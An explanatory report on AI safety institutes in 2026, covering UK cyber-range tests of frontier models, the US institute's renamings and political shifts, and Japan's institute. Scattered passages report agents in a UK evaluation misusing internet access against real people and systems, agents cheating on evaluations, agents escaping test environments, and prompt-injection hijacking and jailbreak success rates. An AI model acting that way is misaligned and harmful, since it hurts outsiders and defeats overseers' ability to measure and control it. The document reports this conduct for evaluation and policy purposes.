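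The testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, so the seven incomplete ones averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps with a smaller budget of 10 million tokens.

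Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview can do it, but not how often. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The institute published its results within a week of Anthropic's announcement and described their limits. The range had no active defenders and lacked many of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. The result applies to weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has some access. Many real organisations have networks like that, so the result is still a cause for concern.

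The UK government responded to the findings that month with an open letter to business leaders. It called the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any the institute had assessed before. It also said the institute estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. That is eightfold growth in a year, up from almost threefold. The word "capabilities" is loose here, because the institute's earlier eight-month figure referred to the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) passed the warning on to the trade body's member technology companies.

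#### A harder range

The institute then built Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and addresses some of the institute's earlier caveats. It designed the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security. The range had automatic protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and separate systems for office work, administration and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the designers did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. The models had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research system.

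On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that one GPT-6.2 Astra run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months on the range and expected it to last much longer.

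The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That view is reasonable, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve its performance. But some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. The designers had also intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, although he called the result a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risks.

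Tests of this kind can do harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that, in a small number of runs of one cyber evaluation, agents had misused their internet access to act against real people and systems outside their task. It had given them this access to imitate a real attacker's tools. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs evaluations. Most of the work was able to resume by 1 October.

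### Software, trends and grants

Much of what the institute produces is meant for other testers. In May 2024 it released Inspect, software for writing and running evaluations, free of charge. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver determines how the model attempts them, such as by giving a single reply or by acting as an agent that can run commands inside a sealed-off computer. The scorer marks the result by comparing it with the right answer or having another model grade it.

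With shared software, a tester can put the same virology questions to two companies' models under the same conditions by changing a single setting. She can also run the same questions with an agent that has access to scientific databases in place of the simple solver, and see how much the tools add. If each laboratory wrote its own version of the test, small differences in wording or marking could be mistaken for differences between the models.

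Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry's standard tool and lower costs for new testing firms. Inspect depends less on the goodwill of the big developers than anything else the institute has made, because anyone can run it on any model they can access.

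The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, combines the institute's test results for more than 30 models since November 2023. In under two years, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% to about 50%. Ministers later contrasted the report's eight-month doubling time with the faster pace.

The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but this was getting harder for some kinds of misuse. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Such improvements help when a model stays on a company's own servers, but much less with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. In the institute's later tests of cyber skills, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek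 V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. Its partners included the Canadian institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund started with £15 million. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the government said the fund had reached £27 million and announced the first 60 or so grants. Applicants could also receive computing power, which university researchers often lack.

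This is more than twice the size of the Forum's AI Safety Fund, and a public body runs it, though companies that build the models provide some of the money, as they do for the Forum's fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute did not fund research, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it should not give them too much to do. The counter-argument is that evaluations can only reveal that a model misbehaves, and somebody has to work out how to prevent it. Alignment is a public good, so a company may underfund it when competitors can use the results for free.

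### The dispute over American models

In September 2026 the institute's dependence on voluntary access became a political problem. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a limited group of approved partners that did not include the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

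De Zoete told Liam Byrne, the committee chair who had complained about the delayed meeting, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By this account, Anthropic had not singled out the British. But a long-standing arrangement with the institute offered little protection if an American company could exclude every foreign body.

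On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's account. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

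The American reasoning has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous whoever has it, so it is safer if fewer people have it before the flaws are repaired. The request also concerned the order of testing and did not permanently bar the British. But a delay can do much of the same damage as a ban. If a company plans to release a model three weeks after finishing it and the American review takes two, one week is left, which is too little time for the institute to run long cyber tests and for the company to fix the problems they uncover.

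British officials played down the impact, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said at Imperial College London on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* includes this part of the speech.

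Gemini 4 Argon was an odd choice of example, because the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the minister, Narayan, did not list all the models. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, went further than his wording by describing the reversal of a policy under which the White House had to approve models first. Narayan announced access before release, which is compatible with the Americans still going first.

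Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s news of the reversal on 11 October. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since that model's launch.

Later evidence supports Narayan's claim as it applies to OpenAI. The company said that the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, and the Zero Energy results show that the test was serious. The claim is less certain for Anthropic, because neither the October announcement nor the December results establish whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

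As of December 2026, the institute is again testing new American models before release, under the same voluntary agreements. Nothing in British law prevents another interruption. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan (2026) did hint at stronger powers in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalling the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament created that inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has expert inspectors but no law for them to enforce. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the October measures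 contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A British law would in any case have limited reach over a model that an American company had not yet offered in Britain, particularly if the American government had asked the company to keep it in the United States.

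## The United States institute and its change of mandate

The American institute should have an easier job than its British counterpart, because most of the companies whose models it tests are based in the United States. But it is much smaller, Congress has never passed a law establishing it, and it has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still call it CAISI.

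### A safety institute inside a measurement agency

In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden gave NIST a series of tasks but did not mention an institute. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, set up the institute within NIST to do much of the work. In the order, printed in the Federal Register, Biden called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems.

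NIST does this kind of work in other fields. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, can buy a NIST sample with a known amount of lead to check its instruments. AI testers had no comparable standard for checking their tests.

NIST also had good relations with industry and no power to punish companies, so they had less reason to fear showing it an unfinished model. But it had little money for the job. Congress allowed up to $10 million for setting up the institute in 2024.

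Because the department had created the institute, it survived when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. For the same reason, a later commerce secretary could change the institute's purpose without asking Congress.

The institute set out its original purpose in May 2024, in a document on its vision, mission and strategic goals. The document started from the premises that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions and communities working on the subject. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, argued that a safety institute was also good for business, because safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

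Most of the outside expertise was to come from a consortium of more than 200 organisations, which the Department of Commerce launched in February 2024. Its members included the leading developers, universities, civil society groups and companies that use AI. They were to help NIST write guidelines on red-teaming, evaluating capabilities, managing risks and marking AI-generated content. Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, data and equipment.

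The consortium advised the institute but did not give it access to unreleased models. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Each company would also work with the institute on research into risks and ways to reduce them. The institute and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Neither company promised to act on the suggestions or to delay a release.

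### Two tests with the British

The American and British institutes first used this access together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. In December they published the results of a second joint test, on OpenAI's o1.

Both tests covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. The testers gave older models the same tasks. They compared Claude with GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and Claude's predecessor, and o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and both versions of Claude.

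To test cyber capabilities, the US institute used 40 public challenges in which a model has to break into a system or decipher something to find hidden text. The new Claude solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best comparison model's 35%. A month later, o1 solved 45%, including every challenge that any of the comparison models had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

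o1's lead of 45% to 35% came from only four of the 40 challenges (18 against 14). The three cryptography challenges it solved are more informative than the percentages, because none of the older models had solved them in the same test.

Another American test measured whether a model could do some of the work of an AI researcher. The model received a machine-learning program and had to make it faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the best improvement people had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. In the test of safeguards, jailbreaks that were already public bypassed Claude's defences in most cases.

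The institutes cautioned that they had tested for a limited time with limited resources, and that more effort might have shown the models to be more capable. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe or fit for release. Still, the two reports remain unusual in American practice because a government body tested leading American models, named them and published the scores, including unflattering ones.

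### What changed in June 2025

Kelly left in February 2025. The new administration had already ordered a new AI policy, and MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* quotes its demand for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", though the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

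Lutnick gave the renamed body six tasks and made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The table compares his statement with what the institute and its parent department announced in 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | US AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Advance the science of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping it secure | Safety dropped as the aim |
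| Testing | Test advanced models for risks to public safety and national security | Lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept, but narrower |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Guidelines | Practices for testing models and managing their risks | Practices for measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with security in place of safety |
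| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
| Other agencies | Joint work on national security tests | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, their spread, possible backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other countries | Build a common approach to safety with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | Replaced |

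The institute's daily work changed less than its stated mandate. CAISI kept the agreements, the testing of dangerous capabilities and its place in NIST. The British institute had changed its name four months earlier, also to emphasise security, but ministers did not ask it to promote British products or resist foreign rules.

Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" could have mattered a great deal, because testers can already demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that some future model will escape human control. Loss of control had been one of the main worries in 2023, and the six tasks do not mention it.

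By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards commerce. In a presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- track competition with China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

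This list does not include assessing whether new models are dangerous, although that may fall under secure deployment. Other slides in the same presentation did include many tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. A list of priorities can satisfy political leaders without changing the technical staff's work, but officials also consult it when money is short and they must decide what to cut.

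NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name. It formally became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, though officials had been using that name for months. It had grown to more than 290 organisations. By October it was called the NIST SI Consortium, with "SI" standing for super intelligence.

That change followed from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), he directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of their documents. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so Lutnick's six tasks reappear almost word for word on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the 2025 renaming, the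 2026 one gave the institute almost no new instructions.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are the clearest product of the new mandate. CAISI ran them to carry out an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policy measures published in July 2025. The instruction was to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

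CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The testers used 19 benchmarks, some of them unpublished, so that the developers could not have trained their models on the answers. The main results were:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
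- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
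- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models.

Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first, third and fourth results give a company some reason to agree, at least about DeepSeek. A business that lets an agent read incoming email needs to know whether a stranger's message can take control of the agent. The companies selling the models had no obvious motive to provide this information about their own products.

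The most serious objection to the choice of tests is that some of the American models' advantage in resisting jailbreaks may come from how companies deliver them. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while three of the four American models run only on their makers' servers, where the makers can add filters and block suspicious customers. Including gpt-oss, the fourth American model, partly answers this objection because it is also open-weight, but one model is little evidence for comparing two national industries.

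The test of political narratives is also one-sided. If Americans will get information from a model, it is reasonable to test whether it repeats the Chinese government's claims about Taiwan. But a neutral study of political influence would also test how models handle the American government's claims, and CAISI had no instruction to do that. A ratio such as "four times as often" should be reported with the underlying rates, because a rise from 2% to 8% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold but would call for very different reactions.

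The cost result depends on choosing benchmarks on which the two models perform about equally. It provides little evidence about costs for users whose tasks are not among the 13, and none about costs for people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

CAISI went on to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to a NIST list of publications, and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The British institute reported its cyber results for these two freely available models as a lag of four to seven months behind closed models, which is more useful for planning. Officials can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before everybody has today's best capabilities, whichever country they come from.

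CAISI shares its findings on unreleased American models confidentially with their developers, but has published its criticism of Chinese models. Readers can therefore see many of the flaws in Chinese models but few of those in American ones, which may give them a distorted picture even if each report is accurate.

### Attacks on agents

CAISI's less political research is mostly about how to test well. One good example began before the change of name, when US AISI studied agent hijacking in January 2025. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, where one message contains an instruction to forward her files to an outside address. A vulnerable agent treats that instruction as an order from the employee.

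The researchers first tried the attacks from an existing test on an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. They then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time. A company relying on the existing test would have thought its agent far safer than it was.

CAISI has since automated the search for better attacks. The system, which NIST described in March 2026, uses an evolutionary algorithm. It tries a set of attacks on a model, keeps the ones that come closest to working, alters them slightly and tries again. The testers then measure how much effort it takes to break each model. This measure can distinguish between models that have the same pass rate. For example, two models might both resist every attack in a standard collection, but one might give way after 20 rounds of this search and the other only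 after 2,000.

Another study found that agents sometimes cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. If an agent finds the answer to a hacking exercise on the internet, for example, its score no longer measures its skill at hacking. CAISI has also drafted guidelines on automated evaluations and published a report on the statistics of testing, in which NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. If an AI model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on all the similar questions that the testers might have asked is still uncertain, and the amount of uncertainty depends on how they chose the 100.

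This work is close to the original reason for putting the institute in a measurement agency. It is also useful to people with no interest in competition with China.

### New agreements and secret results

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, the government now had arrangements with five of the most important American developers. Meta was not among the companies named.

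The agreements let testers do more than customers can. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If the public version of a model refuses to help plan an attack on a power station, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model is capable of helping. Someone who stole the model or had a better jailbreak would get past the refusal. The companies also waive the terms of service that normally forbid customers from attacking their models.

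In its May announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is a respectable number for so small an organisation, but it includes assessments made after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is lower. NIST did not say how long the tests took, how many covered each type of risk or how often they found something serious. Only a handful of the models have been named publicly.

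Some secrecy is sensible, because nobody outside government needs the full transcript of a successful test on nerve agents. But an institute can publish scores, conditions and limitations without giving instructions for an attack, as the British institute does and the US institute did in 2024.

CAISI does not have all the expertise it needs. For example, a chemist can judge whether a model's recipe for a toxic compound would work, but very few AI engineers can. US AISI therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, which CAISI still chairs. In March 2026 the other members were the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists from these agencies can take part in the tests, and CAISI passes the findings back to them. The May agreements also allow testing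 in classified facilities, where an agency can compare a model's answers with secrets it could not show to a company.

CAISI also has agreements with other kinds of partners. It is working with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to evaluate AI products before agencies buy them. Evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND give it access to private benchmarks and data. This is sensible for an agency with little money, since it can use a test that would have taken its own staff a year to build.

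### Directors, money and law

CAISI had difficulty keeping a director in 2026. In April the government appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, and removed him after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one. Commerce officials expected to name somebody within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November.

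That date comes from an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. On 16 October, however, CAISI joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get out of control.

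The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cyber incidents, in which somebody attacks a computer system, from what the agencies call control incidents. In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An agent that breaks out of its test environment on its own to help it finish a task has caused a control incident. If an attacker's hidden message makes an agent delete a database, however, the agencies treat the action as instructed and the main cause as an ordinary attack.

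The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. They advise developers to give each agent as little access as possible, prepare ways to stop it quickly, and confirm that an incident is contained before letting agents resume work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that developers should also notify the government. Members of the consortium commented on the text.

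Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks did not include loss of control. The subject came back because agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026, which made the risk clear to anyone. This counts in favour of keeping a technical body even under an unsympathetic mandate, since its staff can return to a subject when events require it. But the public cannot learn from guidance written for companies what the government has found out about those companies' models.

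#### How much money it has

Reports of CAISI's budget differ widely. The Associated Press reports that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, reports that the spending bill for the 2026 financial year gave it $55 million.

The $55 million figure most likely covers NIST's whole AI programme, and the $10 million figure only CAISI's share. The programme also includes a larger body of work in the Information Technology Laboratory, on subjects such as deepfakes and the trustworthiness of AI systems. The smaller figure matches what Congress allowed in 2024 and is more consistent with complaints that the center is underfunded. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.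 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for it.

Support for the center from a company it tests may look suspicious. The company may simply prefer dealing with one competent federal tester to dealing with fifty states, but it may also hope that voluntary testing on friendly terms will make compulsory testing seem unnecessary.

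#### Attempts to put it into law

Obernolte has sponsored a bill to write CAISI's existence and duties into statute. This would make it harder for a secretary to abolish the center or rewrite its duties in a press release. It would also give people considering leaving a well-paid job to work there some assurance that the center would still exist in two years. It would not guarantee good leadership or enough funding, which Congress decides every year. Senators from both parties have also revived a bill on AI standards and testing facilities.

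None of this had become law by the start of December 2026. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that she had introduced with Obernolte. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and add audits for systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new Congress may be more eager to regulate than the last one, but Trump can veto its bills, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

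### The White House takes over

In June 2026 the government set up a three-step system for testing frontier models and gave the main decision to the NSA. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, less than a month after CAISI announced its new agreements.

First, agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Second, the developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Third, the developer and the government choose those partners together, which might include banks or electricity companies that need to repair their systems before criminals get a similar model.

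Under the framework, officials could begin testing a new model 30 days before the company plans to release it to partners. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

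The order does not name CAISI. When the responsible agencies design the system, they must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. When the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, he must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he does not have to consult NIST. A year earlier, Lutnick had presented CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing.

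There are good reasons to rely on the NSA to judge cyber capabilities. It routinely breaks into foreign networks, knows which flaws matter, and has far more people and money than CAISI. It can also compare a model's abilities with secret techniques. But it is a poor choice if the results are meant to inform the public, and its expertise does not extend to biology or chemistry. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the new system has no equivalent of CAISI's work on other dangers.

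*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said in early August that the framework had been completed on time. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the government had still not released it on 10 September. The tests themselves have to be secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret too.

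Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain early access to very valuable technology. Liu proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the partners. These centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

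The White House then turned to self-policing by industry. On the day Trump ordered the change to "super intelligence", he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

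Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its three vice chairs reportedly come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the Office of Personnel Management, so none of the four comes from CAISI's department. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards to the government.

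On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had reportedly asked companies in September to withhold new models from the British institute. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

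Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because reports have little effect if nobody senior reads them, and the British institute has benefited from its closeness to the prime minister. Critics fear that officials could weaken or withhold findings that embarrass a favoured company. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing now that the center has stopped publishing its evaluations.

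Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, said on 12 October that the government would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports his suggestion that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. This would require people who can test a frontier model without relying on its maker. CAISI has a small number of such people, and agreements that give them access to models. Whether they are assigned this work may depend on the Force's report, which is due 120 days after the Force began work, or in early February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement.

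## Institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia and the European Union

The British and American institutes employ people who test frontier models themselves. Other governments have since created bodies with the same or similar names, but many do different work. Japan's institute mainly coordinates other organisations, Canada's institute pays for much of its research to be done elsewhere, and the European Union's body can fine companies. Governments with AI safety institutes may therefore differ widely in how much they know about the latest models.

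### Japan and India: coordinating other people's work

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) counts 12 ministries and agencies and five other organisations among its participants. They include the National Police Agency and the Digital Agency, both listed in the launch notice from the economy ministry, METI. This breadth is useful for problems that involve several parts of government, such as fraud with cloned voices, which concerns the police, the telephone companies' regulator and whoever writes the rules for AI developers.

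In July 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) described its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote the safe and secure use of AI. It says it is not a research and development body, and one of its partners, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), does much of the technical research. According to a presentation the institute published that September (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025), AIST's work includes developing ways to evaluate data, models and whole AI systems, and producing software tools and research articles.

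If a hospital wants to check a chatbot that summarises patients' records, Japan's institute can advise it on which risks to look for and how to organise the tests. AIST may have written a suitable tool, but the hospital or its supplier has to run it. The institute's best-known products offer this kind of advice. They are two guides from September 2024, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and one on how to carry out red-teaming. Araujo and colleagues regard such work as a light-touch form of standard-setting, because nobody has to follow the procedures.

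The Japan AI Safety Institute also defines "safety" more broadly than its British counterpart. Its definition includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and it counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. A hiring tool that penalizes women would be a safety problem under this definition, but the British institute no longer has to examine such tools.

The Japanese institute's size is hard to determine. Araujo and colleagues found its funding "unclear" in 2024. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* describes six teams under Akiko Murakami, formerly of IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan.

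Claude Mythos led the Japanese government to conclude that coordination was not enough. On 19 June 2026, six months after adopting its first national AI plan, the government published a draft revision that would give the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). Under the draft, the institute would assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and seek access to the newest ones through developers and foreign governments, as Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported. The government would then use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster.

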